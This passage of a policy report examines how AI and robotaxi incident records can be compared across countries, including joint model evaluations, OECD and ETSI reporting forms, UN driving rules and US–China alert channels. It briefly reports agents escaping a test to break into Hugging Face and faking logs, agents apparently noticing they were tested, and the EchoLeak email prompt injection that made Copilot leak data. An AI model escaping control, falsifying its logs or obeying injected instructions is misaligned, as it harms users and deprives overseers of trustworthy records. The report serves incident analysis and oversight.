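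Such entries can help governments plan. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) tests its rules for when a country should alert others on ten incidents, several of them from AIID. In one, a group linked to China used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries. The rules called for escalation in that case. They excluded another entry, on Israel's reported use of AI to identify military targets, because they do not cover military AI.

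Investigators can also use incident databases to decide where to look. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with what the companies involved had told American investors about their AI risks. In half the cases, the company had not disclosed the type of risk involved before the incident, nor did it in its next regular filing. The figure was 98% for harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues don't treat a missing disclosure as a breach of the law, because companies need only disclose risks that matter to investors. But a regulator could take the list of undisclosed risks to each company and ask how many similar incidents it knows about.

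## Other evidence when reports cannot be compared

When two countries' published records aren't comparable, an analyst can compare one company's reports from both countries to see how much the reporting rules matter. Testers can also give both countries' systems the same tasks, and investigators can examine what happened in individual incidents. Each method supports a narrower claim than "country A's AI is safer than country B's".

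### One system under two sets of rules

Suppose a company runs the same robotaxis in countries A and B, and they crash equally often per km in both. Call the true rate r and the two capture shares c(A) and c(B). Since a published rate is the true rate multiplied by the capture share,

published rate in A ÷ published rate in B = (r × c(A)) ÷ (r × c(B)) = c(A) ÷ c(B).

If two countries have the same true incident rate, the ratio of their published rates shows how much more complete one record is than the other. It doesn't show how complete either record is, because records that capture 90% and 30% of incidents give the same ratio as records that capture 30% and 10%.

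In an invented example, the company has 60 published crashes in country A and 20 in country B, over 10 million km in each. Its published rates are 6 and 2 per million km, so A's record captures three times as large a share of crashes. An analyst can use this factor of three to correct a comparison of the two countries' domestic fleets. If A's fleet has 9 published crashes per million km and B's has 4.5, A's looks twice as dangerous. Dividing that ratio of 2 by the factor of 3 gives 0.67, so A's fleet crashes a third less often than B's.

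Chance makes this comparison less certain. With counts of 60 and 20, the 95% interval for the capture ratio is about 1.8 to 5, so the corrected comparison ranges from 0.4 to 1.1. Allowing for chance in the domestic fleets' own counts would widen that range.

The assumption of equal true rates is a bigger problem. If harder roads make the company's cars crash k times as often in A as in B, the published ratio equals k × c(A) ÷ c(B), and the two published rates are not enough to separate k from the capture shares. In the example, A's fleet loses its advantage once k exceeds 1.5. Differences that large occur even within one country. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is about 1.7 times as high in Los Angeles as in Austin, although it reports both under the same federal rules.

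Differences in software or users can also distort a comparison between countries. A company may run an older version of its software in a country that requires new approval for each upgrade. A chatbot may have more teenage users in one country, and so more conversations about self-harm. The analyst should compare records from the same software version, the same months and the same type of street or user, as far as the data allow.

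Severe crashes can be used to partly check k. Suppose both countries record nearly every air bag deployment, and the company has 1.2 times as many per km in A as in B. Then k is probably about 1.2, and the capture ratio for all crashes falls from 3 to 2.5. This works only if A's roads raise the rates of minor and severe crashes by the same factor.

The company's crash rates can also serve as a common baseline. A's domestic fleet has 1.5 times the company's published crash rate in A, and B's has 2.25 times the company's rate in B. If the company and the domestic fleet in each country use the same roads and report crashes equally fully, this comparison removes the effects of both roads and reporting rules. It shows which domestic fleet drives better relative to the same competitor, which a comparison with local human drivers can't do.

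Baidu tested in both California and Beijing, which might have allowed a comparison of the two records, but Beijing didn't publish Baidu's disengagement rate. Developers of general-purpose AI that must report to both the EU and California now offer a better comparison, especially for incidents inside the developer, such as the Hugging Face break-in, because both authorities judge the same event. If a developer reported eight internal incidents from one year to the EU and two to California, the EU's record would have captured four times as large a share of the developer's internal incidents that year. The break-in alone isn't enough to estimate this ratio, and officials would have to exchange their counts because most reports are confidential.

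### Giving systems the same test

A standard track test for automatic braking fixes the car's speed, the lighting and the path of a dummy pedestrian, so a laboratory in another country can repeat it. Governments are trying to develop similarly repeatable tests for AI models. According to the UK AI Security Institute's post *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US formed a network of such institutes in 2024. China is not a member. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues examined the network's three published joint exercises.

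| Exercise | Models | Languages | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | English, plus one test in 14 languages | School maths, reading, multilingual ability |
| Second, 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | 10 | Handling harmful requests and attempts to bypass safeguards |
| Third, 2025 | Two unnamed agents for fraud and data leaks, two for hacking | 9 for fraud and leaks | Carrying out tasks with software tools |

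In the first exercise, American, British and Singaporean teams tested the same model, so any difference in its scores came from the testing or from chance. On a set of maths problems, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported 96.4% correct for the US team, 94.8% for the UK and, at first, 89.9% for Singapore. Singapore's initial error rate was nearly three times the US rate. The teams shared their code and logs and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted answers and how long the model's reasoning could be. Singapore's score then rose to 96.2%.

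On the reading test, the teams deliberately used different prompts. Scores ranged from 73.3 in the UK to 82.7 in the US, where testers had asked the model to reason step by step and refined their instructions. Careful prompting shows what a model can do, while a plain prompt may be closer to ordinary use, so neither approach is wrong. But a buyer comparing a model tested in the UK with another tested in the US could mistake a nine-point gap caused by prompting for a difference between the models.

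Singapore ran the second exercise's tests in all ten languages, which removed most of the differences between testers, but scoring was still a problem. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that people judged an average of 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. When an AI model scored the same responses, its scores differed from the human verdicts on 18.9% of those in Japanese and 15.0% of those in Telugu. These differences arose most often when the AI model accepted a response that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information.

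Translating a prompt also doesn't guarantee that it tests the same thing. Canadian testers pointed out that a prompt about copying T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* couldn't test respect for copyright under Canadian law, because the poem's copyright expired there in 2016.

The results of the third exercise, which tested agents, were even harder to interpret. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave two agents 156 tasks per language involving fraud or sensitive information. One behaved acceptably in about 46% of cases on average and the other in 23%. With 156 tasks, chance alone can move a score of 50% by about eight points either way. The AI judges disagreed with human annotators on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and language.

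Some agents also passed safety tests because they were incompetent. When testers hid malicious instructions in otherwise harmless tasks, the agents did better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team found many more failed attempts to use tools in Farsi and concluded that the agents were worse at following the malicious instructions, not better at recognising them. The team expects safety in Farsi to decline as the models improve.

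In the hacking tests, British, Australian and EU testers changed one setting at a time. Rewording the prompt or removing a tool had no significant effect, and doubling the amount of text an agent could process barely helped. The choice of benchmark mattered most. More randomness in the output worsened one model's results but not the other's, though the affected model is different in the detailed results and the summary. Prompting had made a large difference in the first exercise, so testers can't assume they know which settings matter. Searches of the logs also found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's, and the instructions for one task referred to a file that didn't exist under that name.

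The network, now called NAAIMES, published its first joint guidance in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends scoring all outputs the same way, but allows different prompts when the goal is to measure each model's best performance. It mainly covers capability tests and leaves out the tests most relevant to incidents, which are tests of agents, of attempts to break safeguards, and of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. UK AISI expects the network's next guidance to focus particularly on agents.

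A government that doubts a foreign score also needs to be able to repeat the test. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya or Canada had run the models in any of the three exercises, although both contributed translations and analysis. The published documents don't show whether the two countries chose this role.

### Why a test score is not a rate of harm

Tests avoid two of the main problems with incident reports, because the testers know how many tasks they ran and can examine every result. But the rate of harm in use depends on three quantities, multiplied together for each type of situation and then added up:

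how often the situation arises × how often the system fails in it × how often that failure causes harm.

A test estimates only the middle one, and only for the situations its designers chose. In this invented example, the test contains equal numbers of malicious requests and ambiguous everyday tasks, but in real use 1 of every 1,000 tasks is malicious and 100 are ambiguous.

| | Model P | Model Q |
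|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on malicious requests | 10% | 30% |
| Failure rate on ambiguous tasks | 4% | 1% |
| Failure rate on the whole test | 7% | 15.5% |
| Failures per 1,000 real tasks | 4.1 | 1.3 |

P looks twice as safe on the test but fails three times as often in use. If malicious requests lead to much worse harm, P could still be the better choice, so a buyer needs the results for each type of task as well as the total.

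Models may also behave differently in a test. Seah and colleagues found at least seven cases in English in which an agent seemed to realise that it was in a simulation. Evaluations also use a fraction of the computing power available in deployment, according to *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting of AI safety researchers. An agent that fails a hacking task with little computing power might succeed with more.

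Finally, a model is only part of a system. One bank might let an agent send payments by itself, while another requires an employee to approve each one. The same model with the same test score would then cause different amounts of harm at the two banks. UK AISI says that how to test whole systems is an open question.

Track tests for cars have similar limits. Beijing's assessment could keep a car that ignored traffic lights off the road, but it couldn't show how often cyclists would block the car's lane or how many crashes would follow. Standard tests are therefore useful for setting a minimum requirement or comparing a specific ability, but poorly suited to estimating how many people a system will hurt.

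### Investigating events and inspecting records

An investigation can explain a failure that public records describe in a single line or omit entirely. For example, the NTSB can compel companies to hand over evidence, and for its 2026 report it reconstructed the two fatal Ford crashes, which Ford had been slow to learn about.

Even with those powers, the NTSB was limited by what the cars and the company had recorded. It investigated these crashes because people had died, so the crashes aren't a representative sample of all crashes or of driving. An equally thorough investigation of two crashes in Wuhan would let a regulator compare how the systems failed and how the companies responded, but not how often each system crashes.

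For AI models, investigators mostly depend on the developer's cooperation. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) notes that key AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations. The value of this access depends on its terms. Adan and colleagues consider an evaluation independent only if evaluators can use their own judgement and publish without undue influence, have the means to run and repeat tests, and can continue the work over time. A company that picks the files limits what investigators can find. Investigators also have to check that the files are genuine, since METR found that agents in the Hugging Face break-in had faked parts of their logs.

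Inspectors can estimate how often incidents happen by reading randomly chosen records, but this is difficult when incidents are rare. Suppose a developer's agents complete a million tasks in a year and the developer reports 50 incidents. An inspector reads 3,000 random tasks and finds no incidents. By the rule of three, there could still have been as many as 1,000 incidents, and the developer would then have reported only 5% of them.

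Inspectors can work more efficiently by starting with tasks that the company's monitoring software flagged as suspicious. If the software flagged 5,000 tasks, and an inspector reads a random 500 of them and finds 20 incidents, the flagged tasks probably contain about 200 incidents, or between 120 and 310 after allowing for chance. The company's 50 reports then cover about a quarter of those incidents, and a smaller share of all incidents if the software missed any. Inspectors who did this in two countries, using the same definition of an incident, could start to correct the published counts.

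### Matching the evidence to the claim

| Evidence | Claim it can support | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| One system reporting in two countries | One record captures a larger share of events | Similar roads, users and software |
| Domestic fleets compared with a company operating in both countries | One fleet drives better relative to that company | Same roads and equally full reporting within each country |
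| The same test for two systems | One system fails more often on those tasks | Same scoring, suitable settings for each system and enough tasks |
| Investigation of one event | What happened, and often why | Access to original records and people |
| Inspection of randomly chosen records | Roughly how many incidents the company didn't report | The inspector chooses the sample, and it contains enough incidents |

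## Common definitions and forms for AI incident reports

If jurisdictions agreed on common definitions, forms or procedures (harmonisation), analysts could skip many of the corrections that comparisons need today. The main proposals for AI incidents in general are voluntary, but countries that apply a UN regulation on self-driving cars must make manufacturers report certain events.

### Four degrees of harmonisation

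Countries can share up to four things:

- a vocabulary, so that "incident" and "near miss" mean the same everywhere
- a form, so that every report has the same fields
- a threshold, so that the duty to report begins at the same severity
- exposure data with audit, so that everyone measures use in the same way and someone independent checks the figures

With a shared vocabulary and form, an official in Tokyo can read a single report from Toronto and understand what happened. Rates still can't be compared when reporting rules differ. In an invented example, robotaxis in country A drive 10 million km in a year and have 100 crashes that injure someone, 20 of which send someone to hospital. In country B they drive 4 million km and have 125 injury crashes, 25 of which send someone to hospital. Country A requires a report of every injury crash, and its operators comply. Country B requires reports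 only of hospital cases, and its operators miss five of the 25. The reported rate is therefore 10 crashes per million km in country A and 5 in country B, although injury crashes are about three times as frequent in country B.

| What the countries share | Country A | Country B | How they appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and form | 100 reports | 20 reports | A five times as bad |
| Also a threshold (hospital cases) | 20 reports | 20 reports | Equal |
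| Also exposure data | 2 per million km | 5 per million km | B 2.5 times as bad |
| Also an audit that finds the missing cases | 2 per million km | 6.25 per million km | B about three times as bad |

A good form can partly replace a shared threshold, because a reader can pick out A's 20 hospital cases from individual reports. This only works if the form asks about hospital treatment and companies have to answer.

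### The OECD's 29 criteria

Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) set out the OECD's common form in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. They gathered 88 possible criteria from four sources: the AI Incident Database and the OECD's news monitor, product recall portal and scheme for classifying AI systems. They kept the ten that appeared in at least three sources, then added 19 that covered something important the ten had missed.

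The table lists all 29 items on the form in their eight groups and marks the seven mandatory ones with an asterisk. The last column gives sample entries for an invented crash, in which a robotaxi turns right across a cycle lane and knocks down a cyclist, who goes to hospital with a broken wrist.

| Group | Criterion | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | 1. Title* | Robotaxi hits cyclist while turning |
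| | 2. Description* | Car turned across a cycle lane and knocked down a cyclist, who broke a wrist |
| | 3. How the AI system relates to the incident* | Direct cause |
| | 4. Submitter* | Safety manager at the operator |
| | 5. Date of first known occurrence | 14 May 2026 |
| | 6. Country | Country A |
| | 7. Supporting material* | Link to a local news story |
| | 8. Name and version of the system | Driving software, version 4.1 |
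| | 9. Developer or deployer | The operator |
| Harm details | 10. Severity* | Incident |
| | 11. Type of harm* | Physical |
| | 12. Amount of harm | One injury |
| | 13. Unintended or wrongful use | No |
| People and planet | 14. Who was affected | General public |
| | 15. Effects on human rights | No |
| | 16. Related AI principles | Safety, robustness |
| Economic context | 17. Industry | Passenger land transport |
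| | 18. Business function | Other: carrying passengers |
| | 19. Critical infrastructure | No |
| | 20. Breadth of deployment | Narrow (one city) |
| Data and input | 21. Link to training data | Left blank |
| AI model | 22. Link to the model | Yes: it recognised the cyclist late |
| | 23. Usage rights | Restricted access |
| | 24. Interaction of several AI systems | No |
| Task and output | 25. Task | Object detection |
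| | 26. Highest level of autonomy | High (no human in the loop) |
| Other information | 27. Action taken | Mitigation: slower turns across cycle lanes |
| | 28. Steps to reproduce | Replay the sensor log in a simulator |
| | 29. Additional information | None |

A regulator abroad could use this report straight away, for instance by asking its own operators how their cars detect cyclists during turns. Criterion 3 also helps readers account for differences between laws, with options for direct causes, contributing factors, failures to act, overreliance or misuse, human error and breaches of the law. The US crash order covers crashes above its thresholds whether or not the automation helped to cause them, so a reader could use this field to select only the crashes it helped to cause.

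The date, country, company and software version are all optional in the OECD's list, so an analyst couldn't assign a report with only the mandatory answers to a year or country unless the description included them. Duplicates would also be hard to spot, because the list has no field for a common identifier like the one NHTSA gives to reports of the same crash.

The main options in the severity field are hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. Since the OECD lets each jurisdiction decide what "serious" means, the broken wrist could be an incident in one country and a serious incident in another. Criterion 12 has room for the number of injuries but no separate option for hospital treatment, so a reader could not rely on the form to find country A's 20 hospital cases.

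The closest measure of exposure is the breadth of deployment, which ranges from a pilot project to use across several sectors or countries. A fleet of 50 cars and a fleet of 5,000 in the same city would both count as narrow. Exposure shouldn't be collected on incident forms anyway, because a company that drives 10 million km without an incident never files one, so those kilometres would be missing from the total. Authorities need a separate, regular report of how much each system was used.

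Perset and colleagues designed the form mainly so that governments could learn from each other's incidents and identify risky systems, and it suits that purpose. They let authorities make more criteria mandatory. For comparisons, the most useful additions to the mandatory criteria would be the date, the country and the software version, along with a new question on hospital treatment.

### ETSI's directory of incident records

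ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting* (2026) is the first part of the specification for the AI Common Incident Expression. It defines a directory entry that helps people find incident records and related material. ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and digital technology, puts the incident form in a second part, which follows the OECD's structure.

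Each directory entry has seven fields:

- the version of the format
- the type of resource, such as a repository of incidents, a technical specification or another directory
- its name
- its address, preferably a permanent link
- contact details for whoever maintains it
- any restrictions on access (optional)
- anything else worth knowing (optional)

Suppose a transport ministry keeps a confidential file of robotaxi crashes. It could list the file as a repository, give an official's contact details and write "authorities only" in the access field. A foreign regulator who found the entry would learn that the file exists and whom to ask about it. If the ministry left the access field blank, readers would assume the file was public.

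Nobody has to run a central directory, because one directory can list others and anyone can copy and extend them. ETSI borrowed this design from a decentralised system for cataloguing software vulnerabilities. It expects three groups to use the directories: independent incident collectors, government authorities, and companies that deal with vulnerabilities in their own AI products. Their needs differ, and ETSI found that AI safety and AI security work require different information.

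The first version has an inconsistency that ETSI can easily fix. Its text allows any one-word description of a resource type, but the machine-readable template in the annex lists only four, so software that enforced the template would reject entries that the text permits.

A directory helps an analyst find a second record to compare with the first, but does little to show whether the two are comparable. For example, it could list both a volunteer database and a legally required crash file as repositories. Authorities could use the last optional field to link to their reporting rules and list the dates those rules changed, which would warn analysts about breaks in the data series.

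### Logs and system details for AI agents

A form that works for a car crash may leave out most of what matters when an AI agent causes harm. Among the work pointing to the need for a common framework, ETSI cites *AI Incidents, Key Components for a Mandatory Reporting Regime*, a January 2025 report by Frase and Dixon of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) contains the most detailed proposal for agents.

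They divide causes into three types. System factors include the training data and the software that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information the agent comes across. Cognitive errors are failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. The term doesn't imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led Copilot to reveal private data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the problem after researchers reported it. Public notices describe what happened, but outsiders can't tell whether Copilot mistook the hidden text for the user's request or recognised it as malicious and complied anyway, two failures that call for different fixes.

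To tell such causes apart, Ezell and colleagues want companies to put some information in every report and keep the rest for investigators:

| Information | In every report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted or non-sensitive extracts | All inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, with times |
| System details | Exact version, links to public documents, non-sensitive settings | Training methods and data, test results, changes between versions |
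| Tools | Which tools the agent had, and what they let it do | What the agent did with them, how it got access, any errors |

With these records, officials could count two countries' events again under one definition and distinguish between incidents that look alike on a form. Ezell and colleagues cite two accidents with the same self-driving vehicle and similar injuries, one caused by unexpected braking and the other by a misread stop sign. Logs have limits, however, because the reasoning that a model writes down does not always match the process that led to its actions.

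A developer that kept the start and end times of every run, including the uneventful ones, could even measure exposure by adding up its agent-hours. But companies delete logs. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it found a violation of its rules, while some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing. If an incident took about two months to discover, as the false tip to the Philadelphia police did, Anthropic could delete the customer's log under its default policy before anyone looked for it. Two countries with the same form and threshold could therefore record different shares of incidents if one requires companies to keep logs for longer.

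Investigators may also need the system as it was at the time of the incident. After a serious incident, the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

### The UN regulation on self-driving cars

The closest thing to binding international reporting rules for AI comes from the UN Economic Commission for Europe, whose forum on vehicle regulations has members far beyond Europe. The forum adopted rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two parallel texts because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals, while Global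 Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that leaves each country to write the rules into its own law.

UN Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. UN News expected it to take effect in about a month (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026), but a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. Even then, a country that has objected or opted out does not have to apply it.

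Neither the United States nor China belongs to the 1958 agreement, so UN Regulation No. 185 will not bind them. Both supported the new rules and belong to the 1998 agreement, which obliges them to do much less. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country should start a process to adopt part or all of the global technical regulation. If it decides it can't, it sends the forum a written explanation. China's representative told a UN working party in January 2026 that the corresponding Chinese regulation builds on the draft and adds more detailed provisions, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

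Under the UN rules, manufacturers must monitor their cars after sale, report on their performance and fit them with devices that store safety data. The early 2026 draft had reports on individual occurrences and reports at regular intervals, and it classed some occurrences as "significant" or "critical". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US trade group for carmakers, suppliers and developers of automated cars, supported the rules overall but criticised the thresholds for these classes. An injury counted if it needed "medical attention", which the group feared could include a visit to a pharmacy for a bandage.

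This threshold differs from the US one. Suppose another car bumps a stationary robotaxi, causing $500 of damage and scraping a passenger's hand, which the passenger treats with a bandage from a pharmacy. On the group's reading, the UN draft could require a report. The US order would not, because nobody went to hospital and the damage was below $1,000.

The group wants the UN thresholds to match those in the US order, which companies already know how to apply. That would help with the injury threshold. But the group also objects to counting every crash after which a car is towed, since minor sensor damage can leave an automated car undrivable. Matching the US order wouldn't solve this problem, because the order also counts tow-aways of automated cars, as NHTSA explains in its notes on the data.

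The group also fears that its members would have to report the same events twice. But a period of double reporting would help analysts. If a company reported on the same American cars under both sets of rules, analysts could compare the two counts and see directly how much the thresholds matter.

Countries that apply the UN rules may still interpret them differently, and delegates have kept working on the details. One proposal on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, would delete "collision" as an example of a failure to meet the regulation's requirements. Another, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would replace a list of maintenance cases that should be reported with a list of what maintenance problems "could include". An authority could read the looser wording as requiring fewer reports.

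The reporting rules may also change soon. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG*, the group responsible for the rules has listed in-service monitoring and reporting among the provisions to amend or improve. Any country that starts collecting reports in 2027 should therefore expect a break in its data series within a few years, and should keep enough detail on each event to recount older ones under the new rules.

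Calculating crash rates from these reports would also require the distance each system drove in each country, preferably split by road type. The regular reports are the obvious place for this figure. The UN rules require audits of manufacturers' safety management systems, but an auditor can approve a company's procedures without checking whether it reported every crash or measured its mileage correctly.

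| Proposal | Vocabulary | Form | Threshold | Exposure data with audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD framework | Yes | Yes, with seven mandatory fields | No | No |
| ETSI, first part | The OECD's | For directory entries only | No | No |
| Ezell and colleagues | The OECD's | Adds logs, versions and tools | No | Logs could supply agent-hours |
| UN rules on automated driving | Yes | Reports on occurrences and at regular intervals | Yes, but open to interpretation | Audits of safety management, which need not check counts |

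### National flexibility

Perset and colleagues argue for leaving much to each country. They intend their framework to complement national reporting rules, not replace them, and they want governments to adopt it early because aligning established systems later would be costly. The framework has few mandatory fields, which makes it easier to adopt. They add that differences in reporting can be informative because they show how people in different places perceive incidents.

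A common text also can't easily override differences between legal systems. In the United States, federal vehicle standards must be objective and measurable, and manufacturers certify their own cars. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation points out that a requirement to drive as well as a "competent and careful human driver" has no agreed baseline, so a manufacturer couldn't certify that its cars meet it. A treaty that forced every country to adopt the UN text unchanged might have lost American support.

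Existing laws on particular products are another reason for flexibility. The AI Act requires makers of AI medical devices to report only breaches of fundamental rights under it, and the same limit applies to some other products whose own laws already require equivalent reports. This spares companies from filing twice. But if an AI diagnostic device contributed to a patient's death, the AI Act's count might leave the case out, while a country without such an exemption would count it.

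Flexibility can defeat the purpose of a common form. If two countries use the OECD's headings but keep their own thresholds, their figures look comparable when they aren't, whereas readers can see that they need to be careful when the formats differ. Differences between countries' reports also don't necessarily reveal differences in perception, since a country may have few reports because its systems fail less often.

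Countries that add to a common core harm comparisons less than countries that remove parts of it. China's more detailed provisions need not harm comparisons, as long as its authorities can pick out the events that the global rules cover. Requiring reports of near misses does no harm either, if the country labels them. But the 1998 agreement also lets countries adopt only part of the text. If one country drops the duty to report injuries and another drops tow-aways, a valid comparison of the two can't use either category, however complete the other records are.

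For robotaxis, a workable core for common reports would be deaths, hospital cases and air bag deployments, each with the date, place and software version, plus regular reports of driverless distance by type of road. Companies in the United States already report those crashes, so the main new burden there would be reporting mileage. Countries could then set lower thresholds for their own use. For general-purpose AI, governments could agree on a similar core of events, such as agents breaking into outside systems, but they would need to agree on a measure of exposure to turn the counts into rates.

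## Getting governments to share incident reports

Common definitions help little if governments do not share their reports. In autumn 2026, governments proposed several ways to exchange reports of AI incidents, but by mid-November none had a public start date.

### Who would send what to whom

| Initiative | Who would report | Events | Recipient | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's pilot | Governments, businesses and other users of AI | Serious failures and near misses | Other participants, by a method they have yet to choose | Proposed on 28 October; no timetable |
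| Paris Call | Governments and AI companies | Serious cyber and AI control incidents, and early signs of serious harm | Governments and other AI companies | Signed on 9 November; no mechanism yet |
| US–China channel | Either government | Serious incidents involving its models | The other government | Agreed in September; no start date |
| US proposal for a notification process | Either government | AI incidents that could affect national security | The other government | Proposed in September; details not public |

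Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a voluntary pilot for sharing AI incident reports across borders at an online meeting of leaders hosted by Finland and Norway. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reports his argument that lessons from serious incidents shouldn't stay within one country or company. According to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026), he wants to hear from organisations that use AI because most safety information now comes from developers, who may miss what happens to their customers. Participants would agree on categories and on what to record, look for a secure way to exchange reports, and test it before deciding on anything larger. They could include events that no law requires anyone to report. Finland and Norway announced expert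 talks among interested countries but didn't say that anyone had accepted the pilot.

The signatories of the Paris Call, including OpenAI and Anthropic, "recognize the value" of sharing timely information on serious incidents and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). This doesn't oblige them to report incidents. They made a firmer promise to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. The Dutch government lists nine states and nine companies as signatories, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. Stanciuc (*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak.

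The United States and China are mainly concerned with emergencies. On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said his government had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, in *Bessent*). Within a week the two governments had agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, 2026, in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). But in October Bessent told Brown (2026, in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*) that he still planned to propose a notification process. It is unclear from public statements whether this process would be separate from the channel or a set of rules for using it.

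On 10 November Bessent said the US-China alert channel would let each country promptly warn the other if one of its own models is involved in a serious incident. He gave no start date and didn't explain how officials would handle alerts, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House hasn't defined an incident. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, claims that the two sides still disagree about who decides what counts as a serious threat and whether each may set its own threshold.

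One of Bessent's own examples shows why the definition matters. He mentioned a case in which Kimi, a Chinese model, sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. If China had to report every serious incident involving its models, it would have to tell the US government that an American company had received that data.

Governments may also not use a channel once they have one. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis. If the AI channel carried no alerts for a year, outsiders couldn't tell whether there had been no incidents or neither side had been willing to report them.

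### A rule for deciding what to send

Governments that agree to exchange reports still need to choose which incidents to pass on. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tests an April 2026 framework for making this choice. Under the framework, officials escalate an incident if it needs international coordination, send an alert if other countries should know about it or may need help, and otherwise discard it.

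The table applies the eight criteria to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. The answers in the last column are an interpretation of the public facts and do not come from the paper.

| Criterion | Question | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI causation | Did AI help cause the incident? | Yes |
| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude it, for example because it is military? | No |
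| 3. Immediate escalation | Did a model help with weapons of mass destruction, did its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) leak, or did the developer lose control? | Arguably, because the agents left OpenAI's closed environment |
| 4. Pattern detection | Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? | Possibly, with the break-ins by Anthropic's model |
| 5a. Harm category | Has harm of a recognised type occurred? | Yes, a security breach |
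| 5b. Harm severity | Is the harm severe or catastrophic (Level 4 or 5 of 5)? | Probably not |
| 6. Cross-border propagation | Does containing it require international coordination? | Probably not |
| 7. Irreversible cross-border harm | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | Probably not |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrow escape reveal a failure that could affect other systems or countries? | Yes, since other agents could escape in the same way |

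If officials decide that OpenAI lost control of its agents, criterion 3 requires them to escalate the incident at once, however little harm it did. Otherwise, the harm is too mild for escalation and criterion 8 leads to an alert. Two governments could easily disagree about what losing control means. In the paper's own tests, an incident involving a misaligned autonomous agent led only to an alert. But other countries would hear about the break-in under either reading, whereas California's officials concluded that their law didn't require a report.

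Criterion 3 copies a rule from the World Health Organization (WHO), under which a country must report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues think such a strict rule makes sense when there is little time to act, the likely harm is severe and irreversible, and nobody can see both the danger and its effects. For example, if a model helps someone design a weapon, the developer may see the conversation but never learn what the user did next.

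Criterion 4 lets officials assess many small incidents together. At its peak, xAI's Grok generated about 6,700 non-consensual deepfake images an hour. Each image might count as moderate harm, but together they led to escalation in the test. That result is uncertain because the deepfakes reached only Level 3 in each category of harm, and the framework has no rule for combining harm across categories.

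Of the ten incidents in the test, five led to escalation, two to alerts and three to no action. The framework worked best for sudden events with an obvious link to AI and badly for continuous harm. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A rule based on the existence of such harm would trigger either all the time or never.

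Gomez and colleagues suggest reacting to an abnormal change in the rate of harm instead, as banks do with fraud losses. This would require companies to use the same categories. Anthropic measures how often its models might disempower users, which overlaps with OpenAI's categories but doesn't match them, so officials couldn't combine or compare the two companies' figures.

Numerical thresholds would make the framework more consistent between countries. The EU uses several for computer failures at financial firms, including more than 100,000 affected clients, a duration of more than 24 hours and losses of more than €100,000. An official in another country can apply these without guessing what "serious" means.

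### Aviation accident investigation

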